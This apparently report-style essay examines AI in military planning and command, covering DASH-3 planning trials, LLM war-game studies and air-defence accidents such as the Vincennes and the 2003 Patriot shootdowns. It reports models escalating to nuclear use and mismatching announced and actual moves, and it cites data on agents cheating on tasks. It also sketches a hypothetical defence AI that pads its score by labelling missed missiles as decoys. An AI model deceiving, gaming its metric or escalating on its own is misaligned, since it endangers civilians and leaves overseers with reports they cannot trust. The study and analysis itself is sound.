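The most direct comparison of AI and human planners comes from DASH-3, an experiment the US Air Force ran with the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis in Las Vegas in September 2025. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that seven teams of developers, six of them from industry, worked with American, Canadian and British operators to produce courses of action for a simulated battle. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike, and others were obscure, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

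The AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. According to War on the Rocks, a viable plan is one that could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. The scores therefore don't show whether the plans would have beaten an enemy.

Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97% result had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The human planners had to absorb the same briefing, about 20 pages long, themselves. Most had trained for air operations and now faced problems that also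 involved space, cyber and naval forces. One had only two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners had just one hour, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure.

An experienced staff doing its normal job would probably score well above 48%. The 97% is the best tool's score, and Henley gives no viability score for the others. The event lasted only two weeks, and the simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

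One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions". Experienced operators still had to finish them and catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some unworkable. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing a plan that units can carry out. Ohlund said none of the industry tools was ready for operational use.

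The difference in speed is harder to dismiss than the difference in quality. A city that needs a plan within five minutes can't use one that takes 19. When there is more time, though, the same result favours keeping people in charge, because an officer who receives a plan after one minute can spend the next 18 checking it. But in DASH-2, an earlier trial in the series, the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Nobody can check that many options carefully, so software would probably have to choose which ones the officer sees.

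### Memory, stress and tiredness

Some of the human planners at DASH-3 forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense. Stress didn't affect the software either.

Tiredness should widen the gap, although a trial built around one-hour problems can't show by how much. The attacks on Ukraine in October 2025 averaged about 170 Shahed-type drones a day. A crew on its twentieth night will be slower and make more mistakes than on its first, while software will treat the same radar data the same way on both nights. This consistency helps less if the enemy has changed tactics in between, because the software may keep making the same mistake, whereas a tired crew may at least notice that something looks odd.

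### Smaller headquarters

An AI coordinator could also make the defenders' command post harder to destroy. A headquarters is large because no commander can absorb all the information a battle produces. Staff sections each follow one part of it, such as intelligence or supplies, and keep a regularly updated assessment called a running estimate. War on the Rocks argues that AI can do much of this work, so a headquarters would need fewer staff and less equipment. It would then give off fewer electronic signals for an enemy to detect, and it could split up and move more easily. US Army planners are already redesigning command posts along these lines after watching Ukrainian forces hide and relocate theirs to survive drones and long-range fire.

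In the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000, which suggests how much AI might reduce the number of staff needed. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that armed forces should rethink the size, location and composition of their headquarters.

A smaller staff has fewer people who can take over if a section chief dies or a network link fails. Officers who have always planned with software may also be unable to plan when the network goes down. War on the Rocks therefore recommends cutting the people who produce information before the people with enough experience to challenge it, and testing smaller staffs at a single headquarters first. An enemy could exploit a staff that had been cut too far without breaking into its software. It could put out decoys and false signals, and the AI would quickly turn them into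 a convincing plan that nobody left at headquarters had the experience to question.

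## Can an AI exercise strategic judgement?

Strategic judgement means deciding what a war is for, how much to risk for it, and what the enemy is probably doing when most of the facts are missing. An AI could be excellent at dividing missiles among batteries and still be bad at this. Several scholars think an AI would have poor strategic judgement, and that faster computers would not fix the problem. Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how the models behave.

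### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information such as where a missile will land, from judgement, which determines how much each outcome matters. They argue that because the two are used together, judgement becomes more valuable as machine learning makes prediction easier. If a battery has one interceptor left, software can predict that one missile will hit the airfield and another an apartment block, but choosing which to stop requires a judgement about which loss matters more.

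People can sometimes make the judgement in advance. For example, a commander can rank the sites in a city once, and software can then apply that ranking thousands of times. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier essay by the same pair, sorts military tasks by how difficult the judgement is and how much good data exists. The table adds an example from the missile raid to each category.

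| | Plenty of good data | Little or unreliable data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People can settle the judgement beforehand** | Machines do well, as in logistics. In the raid: matching interceptors to familiar missiles | Automation is risky and may hit the wrong target. In the raid: an unknown object that could be a friendly jet |
| **The judgement depends on the case** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning. In the raid: where to move the batteries next week | People do better, as in strategy and command. In the raid: whether to bomb the launch sites |

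Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armed forces that use more AI to depend more on human judgement, including that of junior soldiers, who will have to decide whether a prediction makes sense in their local situation.

Their account suited the software of its time, which needed someone to spell out the value of each outcome. A language model can take an aim in ordinary words, such as "keep the hospitals and the power supply working", and apply it to cases that nobody listed. If an officer asks whether to save the airfield or the apartments, it can pick one and give reasons, so a machine can now produce something that functions as a judgement. But the priorities behind its answer come partly from its training text and partly from the company that trained it, and the government fighting the war may not share them.

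Goldfarb and Lindsay did not rule out machines that can exercise judgement. In remarks quoted by OODA Loop, a technology website, they ask when people will automate judgement and whether some parts of it can never be automated.

### Too few wars to learn from

Machine learning needs many examples of whatever it has to predict. Air defence provides them, because every drone or missile in a raid has a flight path and an outcome that the defenders can try to record. Governments decide to start, widen or end a war far less often, and there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. Each of these decisions is also different, and nobody can see how the other choice would have turned out.

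The published text that models learn from is also skewed toward threats. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private, where a model trained on published text can't learn from them.

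Designers can try to make up for the shortage of real wars to train on by using simulations. AlphaZero trained on the real rules of chess, but the rules in a war simulator include its designers' guesses about how an enemy will react, so a program trained there becomes good at beating an enemy that behaves as they guessed. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, warns in an article for CSIS that a real opponent will often try to change the rules or invent new ones.

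Skill can fail to transfer even between similar tasks. In 2020 an AI program beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. But *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023), citing Goldfarb and Lindsay, reports that a simpler threat fooled the program after it had adapted to complicated ones.

Experiments at the US Army War College with staff officers from US Army Northern Command found more basic faults in language models. Military Strategy Magazine reports that the models could not calculate reliably or really reason about geography, and had no dependable long-term memory. Engineers can fix much of this by connecting a model to a calculator, a map and a database, but there would still be too few wars for it to learn from.

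Human commanders face the same shortage, though. Few generals have led forces in more than one or two large wars, and none has experienced a nuclear exchange. They learn from exercises, history books and many of the same strategists whose work the models are trained on. They also have a lifetime of experience dealing with frightened, proud and tired people, and it is an open question how much of that a model can learn from text.

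### Deceiving the model

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that an enemy facing a good prediction system will try to change the problem. Suppose an attacker sends cheap drones along the river for four nights, always half an hour before the missiles. Software that learns from recent raids may start to treat the drones as a half-hour warning and hold back its best interceptors. The attacker can exploit this on the fifth night by sending the missiles and drones together.

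The enemy could also corrupt the data the software learns from, or target the people it depends on. If an attacker discovered that the AI gives low priority to a district where one ally's troops live, it could hit that district repeatedly until the ally's government withdrew its batteries. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that attacks on the cohesion of alliances and societies will become more attractive as armed forces rely more on AI.

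An enemy who obtains an AI commander's model, or one much like it, can try thousands of tricks on it in private and then use whichever works best. Nobody can rehearse against a human general in that way. Human commanders can be deceived too, and an AI that compares every sensor at once may spot a decoy that a tired officer would miss. But being better than people on average gives limited protection against tricks tested this way. Hunter and Bowen cite a human player's victory over a Go program in 2023, years after such programs had overtaken the best players.

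### Hunter and Bowen's case against an AI general

Hunter and Bowen argue that machine learning relies on induction, which draws a general rule from many cases, while war demands abduction, which looks for the most plausible explanation of something puzzling. In their view, no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction.

Suppose nightly raids on a city stop for a week. Induction from months of attacks suggests that they will soon resume at the usual rate. An officer who asks why they stopped may consider that the enemy has run out of missiles, is saving them for a much larger attack, or wants to negotiate. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the record may contain no earlier week like this one.

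*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, partly answers this objection by noting that human military intelligence also relies on induction, such as studying an enemy's recent operations, and deduction, such as reasoning from the enemy's doctrine. That is true, but Hunter and Bowen could reply that a good commander does more than this.

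The claim that machines can never perform abduction looks too strong, because language models now offer explanations. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a set of simulated crises in which one model wrote that its rival's mismatched signals suggested either deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and that it should assume deception. This has the form of abduction, whatever computation produced it, though a fluent explanation can still be wrong.

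Hunter and Bowen describe undecidability, the fact that some problems have no procedure that always finds the right answer, as the biggest hurdle. They cite work showing that one can build a general-purpose computer inside the card game Magic: The Gathering, which is enough to create such problems. If games can be that complicated, war surely can. But the limit applies to every fixed procedure, including one that a human staff follows. A general only needs a method that is better than the alternatives, even if it is sometimes wrong.

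### Johnson's AI commander problem

Johnson, writing for the European Leadership Network, worries that an AI could become a commander without anybody appointing it, which he calls the "AI commander problem". If armed forces automate the steps between observing and acting, the AI becomes a strategic actor in its own right, perhaps by accident.

He illustrates this with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027. A swarm of Chinese drones receives a warning that an American carrier group is a threat. The drones are low on power and out of contact with headquarters, so they decide to attack on their own. Choosing a target is normally a tactical decision, but the United States responds by striking a naval base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. China sees this as an attack on its nuclear deterrent, strikes American forces in Japan and Guam, and sets off a nuclear weapon at high altitude off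 Hawaii.

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) concludes that confining AI to tactical decisions will do little to limit its strategic effects. He draws on Charles Perrow, who studied how organisations fail and worried most about systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and in which one event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Two automated forces facing each other could easily fit that description.

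The Taiwan story shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is likely. People can start one too. The US general Charles Krulak used the phrase "strategic corporal" for a junior soldier whose actions have consequences far beyond the battlefield. Developers could also have programmed Johnson's drones to turn back if they lost contact. But then an enemy could defeat the swarm by jamming its radio link, so armed forces have a reason to want drones that carry on alone.

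Johnson recommends human approval for critical decisions, strict rules about when an AI may decide, and training on a wide range of scenarios. He doesn't expect these to remove the problem completely.

### When every headquarters uses the same model

The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that officers develop this ability by making decisions themselves, and that it will weaken if they mostly approve decisions made by software.

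They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture". If most headquarters use similar models, their staffs will come to see things the same way, and nobody will notice what the models miss. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises the same worry about mission command. An army could leave decisions to its junior leaders and still centralise them if those leaders all consult the same imperfect model.

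Suppose the enemy stages a feint, and each of three headquarters has a 20% chance of falling for it. If they judge independently, the chance that the feint fools all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they all follow the same model, and the model has the same 20% chance of error, that chance rises to 20%. The feint fools an average of 0.6 headquarters in both cases, but when the shared model is wrong, no headquarters is left to notice the mistake.

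An army could reduce this danger by using models from several companies. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to keep officers in practice by making them write down the reasoning behind their decisions, argue against the software's advice and maintain a way of working without it. Their argument is partly a forecast, because armed forces started using language models for planning only a few years ago.

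Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, proposes that armed forces focus on how well an AI fits the human team around it rather than on the model's own reliability. By that standard, an AI with mediocre strategic judgement could still help a staff that challenges its advice, and a much better one could do harm if the staff stopped thinking for themselves.

### The first simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which copies of the same language model ran a world of eight imaginary countries. Each simulation lasted 14 turns of one day each. On every turn, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack.

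The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 simulations. The scenarios began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

Rivera and colleagues measured escalation by scoring each action, from −2 for easing tensions to 60 for a nuclear attack, and averaging the countries' totals. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from about 10 to 26 in the calm scenario. No model significantly reduced escalation in any scenario, though most of the increases between the first turn and the last were not statistically significant either.

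GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2% of the actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of those by the raw version of GPT-4. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Safety training evidently made a large difference, even in models from 2023.

The variation between runs is harder to dismiss. From the same starting situation, the same model could escalate little in one run and suddenly in another. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, and Rivera and colleagues could not easily predict when. Part of the variation came from a setting that makes a model's answers partly random, and a developer can turn that setting down. But even if the model always gave the same answer to the same question, a small change in an intelligence report might produce a very different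 order.

This study had no human players, but another from 2024, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. Giving people and machines the same problem is the right kind of test for an AI commander, but models from 2024 or earlier are now outdated.

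### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran his simulations with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. These models are much newer than those in the 2024 studies, though their makers have since released stronger ones. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

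On every turn, each model went through the same steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its rival's intentions.
2. It forecast the rival's next move and stated how confident it was.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the rival's choice for that turn.

The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. The scenario set a deadline in 12 games, and the other nine were open-ended. The table's win counts exclude the three games in which a model played against itself, but the last column includes them.

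| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Share of games in which it used nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just an alert, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models could also choose from eight ways of giving ground, ranging from a minimal concession to surrender, but none ever did, even when losing badly.

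GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It was cautious when there was no deadline, and its rivals took advantage. With a deadline, it could turn suddenly to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then ordered a nuclear campaign on turn 19. The sample is small, and only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenarios' other details.

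If the effect is real, it matters a great deal for defence. The best argument for an AI commander is that people have too little time to decide, and GPT-5.2's behaviour changed when it faced a short deadline. An armed force that tested it only in slow-moving crises would wrongly expect it to behave the same way in fast ones.

### How much the nuclear results prove

A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises one of Payne's rules. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe, never milder. These accidents happened 46 times in the 21 games, and Payne's totals count them along with deliberate choices.

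Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser option that an accident escalated. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. According to the same post, actions at or above tactical nuclear strikes made up no more than 11% of any model's choices. The 95% figure is much higher because it counts every game that included at least one such action.

The tournament also had no human players, and its rules favoured aggression. A model that accepted a small loss of territory to avoid a nuclear war would lose the game, although many governments would prefer that outcome to nuclear war. The results are also not evidence that models became more warlike between 2024 and 2026, because Payne's games were set in nuclear crises, while some of Rivera's started in a calm world.

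Panda and Reddie object that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who fight wars. This is a good reason not to use these games to forecast a human crisis, but it matters much less when the question is how an AI would behave in command. Their explanation for the escalation, that the training text is mostly about threats, would also apply to an AI commander built on the same kind of model. Developers might be able to fix this by adding more material on how to end wars or accept a limited defeat.

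Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles. He is more concerned that such models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. A strategist could reject a model's recommendation to escalate, but might never see an option to concede if the model did not list one.

### What the models got right and wrong

The simulations count against the simplest version of Hunter and Bowen's argument. The models described their rivals' habits well, kept track of reputations and sometimes explained why a rival might be bluffing. Claude also managed its own reputation. At low levels of escalation its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust.

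But the models made mistakes of the kind that Hunter and Bowen would expect. Near the end of one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was close to total victory over GPT-5.2. It noted that GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat and not acted on it, and wrote, correctly, that desperation might change this. Yet it gave more weight to its rival's earlier restraint, forecast a milder move than the one GPT-5.2 made, and lost.

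People make this mistake too. Payne compares such errors with those of leaders before the First World War, who underestimated their opponents' resolve. No humans played the same games, so we can't tell whether Claude did better or worse than an experienced diplomat would have.

The results also give some support to the worry about shared models. The three models had quite different styles, so an army that consulted all of them would get some variety, but none of them ever conceded anything. If a government had asked all three how to get out of a losing war, their agreement would have looked like confirmation, but it might only have reflected similar training.

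### Does an AI pursue the aim it was given?

An AI commander could have good judgement and use it for the wrong purpose. GPT-5.2 may be an example. In the open-ended games, it often described correctly how its rival was exploiting its restraint, but stayed restrained. When it played a copy of itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one slowly lost territory throughout.

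Payne suspects the cause is a stage of training in which human raters reward answers they find helpful and harmless. A model that has learned to avoid aggressive answers may still avoid them in a war game, even when they would help it win. He can't prove this from outside OpenAI, which made the model.

It is also unclear whether GPT-5.2 departed from its aim, because Payne assumed that each side was meant to seek its state's security but did not make this explicit in the game's code. A government that feared nuclear war above all might think GPT-5.2 played wisely, while one that wanted every village defended would think it had disobeyed. Real commanders often leave similar gaps in their orders. If one orders an AI to "defend the city" without specifying how much risk of a wider war the defence is worth, the AI has to fill in the answer.

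An AI can also depart from its instructions by cheating, which means satisfying the test of success without doing the job. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published how often AI agents cheated on tasks in its own tests. The best model cheated in fewer than one run in a hundred, and the worst in more than half. The tasks weren't military, so these rates can't be applied to a battlefield. But the models differed so much that the choice of model could matter more than any general view about whether AI follows its instructions.

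In the missile raid, headquarters might judge the AI by the share of identified missiles that it stops. The AI could raise this figure by assigning its interceptors better, or by labelling doubtful objects as decoys so that a missile it failed to stop would not count. Both would look like progress in the nightly report until someone compared the report with the damage on the ground. The crews would have even less information, because an order to ignore an object looks the same whether the AI has good evidence that it is a decoy or is protecting its score.

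## What happened when automated systems helped run air and missile defences?

The closest real precedents for an AI coordinating a city's defence are older air-defence and early-warning systems. Their software tracked and sorted targets, and sometimes fired, while people had minutes or seconds to decide whether to go along with it.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars, computers and missiles that tracks many targets at once and guides weapons to them. Its tapes recorded what most of the consoles showed and which buttons their operators pressed. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those tapes with what the crew remembered.

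The Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Aegis picked it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. A sailor labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran. The crew had an airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

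About three minutes later, an operator's console showed a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aircraft transponders answer a radio query with a code, which air defenders use to tell friend from foe. The airliner was sending a different code, the only one Aegis recorded for it. The investigators concluded that the operator had aimed his query at the airfield during take-off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The query's aim didn't follow the plane, so the console had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

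The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large shared screen, where the crew's own mistake then looked like data. One officer jumped up and said that the plane might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him but was mostly occupied with the boats. Sailors on another American ship, the USS Sides, recalled identifying the plane as a regular airline flight, but their tactical officer did not remember hearing them say so.

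The airliner didn't respond to repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilot was busy with the climb and wasn't listening to the emergency frequency. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held back. At about 15 miles, a petty officer began calling out that the plane was descending, although it was climbing and his own console should have shown him that. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The large screen Rogers was watching couldn't display altitude. Seven minutes after take-off, Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

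Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already expect.

### Did the crew reject the machine?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the Vincennes case as bias against automation, because Aegis identified the plane as civilian and the crew did not seem to recognise this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the crew rejected a correct identification, and calls this an example of algorithm aversion.

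The official record doesn't support this. Admiral William Crowe, then the highest-ranking US officer, wrote when he approved the findings that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. It supplied the altitude, speed and transponder code, which people had to interpret. Aegis gave the Vincennes crew no recommendation to hold fire that they could have overruled. The error also began with an operator who believed his console, which is closer to automation bias. Later, the crew ignored correct data because they trusted each other.

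The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. He added that even without the F-14 label, the plane would have remained an assumed enemy and the crew would probably have acted the same way. If he was right, the standing order contributed more to the decision to fire than the misread console did.

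Crist had that order corrected. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Carlucci also told Central Command to withdraw the one administrative censure it had issued, according to his memorandum in the Department of Defense report.

Washington received the crew's mistaken account before it received the tapes. Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving, that it was at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, and that it was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with the findings, which contradicted all of them.

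### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, relied on classifications that were wrong. The United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries, mostly against Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage.

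Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, Patriot software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, probably because its transponder had failed. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. In April, the software misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot missile shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

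The Defense Science Board found several causes:

- **Identification.** The equipment for telling friend from foe performed very poorly. It had done so in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- **Isolation.** Links between Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- **Trust.** Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but there were only nine missiles in a sky that also held about 41,000 coalition flights.

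The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or only about one in 20,000. Because there were so few missiles, this was still one friendly aircraft for every four or five missiles they engaged. If hundreds of missiles had come and few friendly aircraft had been flying, the same error rate might have been acceptable for the sake of speed, and the crews' trust in the software would have been better calibrated.

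The board recommended repairing the identification equipment, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. Its report does not establish how far the Army followed this advice.

Pilots lost confidence in the batteries too. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter and the fighter responded by bombing a radar. The Defense Science Board says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy one. An F-16 pilot later complained to a reporter that Patriots had regularly been locking on to friendly aircraft, and said there was now one fewer radar to target them.

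If the AI coordinating missile batteries for the city under attack shot down one allied jet, other pilots might refuse to fly over the city or might fire on any radar that tracked them. A safe corridor would help only if the pilots trusted every crew, and the software, not to fire on aircraft inside it.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer similar kinds of automation, but the two services have used them differently. The table draws on the comparison by Kahn and colleagues.

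| | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying what the radar sees | Sailors do it, or switch on separate sets of preset rules | Operators do it, or switch on an automatic mode |
| Picking out threats for a person to engage | Available | Available |
| Firing without a person's approval | Available, and a person can stop it | Available, and a person can stop it |
| How people worked with it | Several sailors could check each identification, even in automatic modes | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default |
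| Training | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment might malfunction | Critics said it relied on rote drills instead of judgement |

Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human. They argue that Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged operators to react quickly and trust the system without question. In some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and a person who could have stopped the engagement confirmed it. The software had already misidentified the target, and the approval step gave that person no reason to refuse.

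The Navy's approach doesn't guarantee caution either. Its 1991 manual advised sailors who got no transponder reply to send aircraft to look at the contact, or to assume it was an enemy if there was no time. A crew could therefore doubt the equipment and still fire.

The comparison supports the claim that training and procedures can change how people use the same kind of machine. It is weaker evidence about which approach is safer, because the accidents happened 15 years apart in very different conditions and the Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes accident. Both services have also used their systems successfully for decades.

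### Phalanx and the last few seconds

Some defences leave too little time for a person to make a decision during the attack. Phalanx, a ship's last defence against missiles, is a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at a target by itself. Suppose a gun like this can hit a missile once it comes within 1,500 metres, and the missile flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound:

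1,500 ÷ 300 = 5 seconds

In a five-second engagement, an operator who needs two seconds to notice the alert and one to press a button has two seconds left to judge whether the target is hostile, and the gun needs some of that time to fire. Against a missile three times as fast, the engagement lasts less than two seconds. Longer-range radar can give the operator an earlier warning, but often can't identify the object.

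The meaningful choice comes earlier, when someone decides whether to switch the gun to automatic. On the day of the shootdown, one of the Vincennes' two Phalanx guns was out of order. The other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on, according to the Department of Defense investigation, so someone had already decided that it should not fire on its own.

Both standby and automatic mode can be the wrong setting for a ship's defensive gun. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark with two missiles while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, and 37 sailors died. In 1991 the Phalanx on the USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of decoy material it had misidentified as a target. The cloud came from the battleship USS Missouri, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

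Sparrow and Henschke note that in some systems similar to the counter-rocket gun, the land-based relative of Phalanx, people are only on the loop, meaning they can stop the system but don't have to approve each shot. They add that Scharre thinks this may become more common, and even necessary, as battles speed up. Removing the need for approval may make little practical difference, because an operator who has to approve each shot can't hesitate for long or the gun will fire too late.

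The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". The operator's attention drifts because they usually have nothing to do, and their skills fade without practice. This is a good argument against relying on the operator's approval, but a commander can still limit in advance when the gun may fire automatically, in which directions, and at what kinds of target.

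### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known case of useful distrust involved a missile warning system. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. Any decision to retaliate belonged to the country's leaders.

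Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since launching only five would leave the United States open to a massive reply. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars had not detected any missiles, although they couldn't have done so until some minutes after launch. He still put the odds of a real attack at about even. Soviet investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

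Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, but nobody can know. The officers above him might also have doubted an attack by five missiles, and the leaders might have waited for radar confirmation. But Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with Washington were very tense, so a confident report of an attack would have reached people already afraid of one. Much of the public account comes from Petrov himself, and nothing as detailed as the Vincennes tapes is available to check it.

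### When distrust helped and when it hurt

Knowing only how much the operators trusted their equipment would not have been enough to predict what happened in these cases. Petrov may have saved a very large number of lives by doubting a machine that was wrong. The Vincennes crew also disregarded what their equipment showed, but the data was correct and 290 people died. The Patriot crews' trust in their system helped them stop nine missiles and also led them to shoot down two friendly aircraft.

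It mattered more whether people had other evidence and used it. Petrov had an argument about American strategy that didn't depend on the satellites. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was on a console in front of the captain's adviser, who didn't look at it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, with a wrong classification, a silent transponder and weak links to other units. Telling them to trust the software less would have given them no new information, and they would still have had to choose between the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft and the risk of a missile hitting their own battery.

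Petrov's reasoning was also less safe as a general rule than it looks in hindsight. An enemy that learned Soviet officers dismissed small attacks could have started with a small one. These cases are famous because something went badly wrong or nearly did, so we can't tell from them how often trust or distrust works out. There is usually no inquiry when a crew accepts a correct classification or rejects a false one.

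### Rule-based systems and current AI

Aegis, Patriot and the Soviet satellites mostly applied rules that people had written. On the Vincennes, for example, one rule automatically labelled an unknown object an assumed enemy only if it was flying at 1,150 knots or more and 55,000 feet or higher. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots and below 14,000 feet. An investigator could read the rule, compare it with the tapes and conclude that the airliner had not triggered it.

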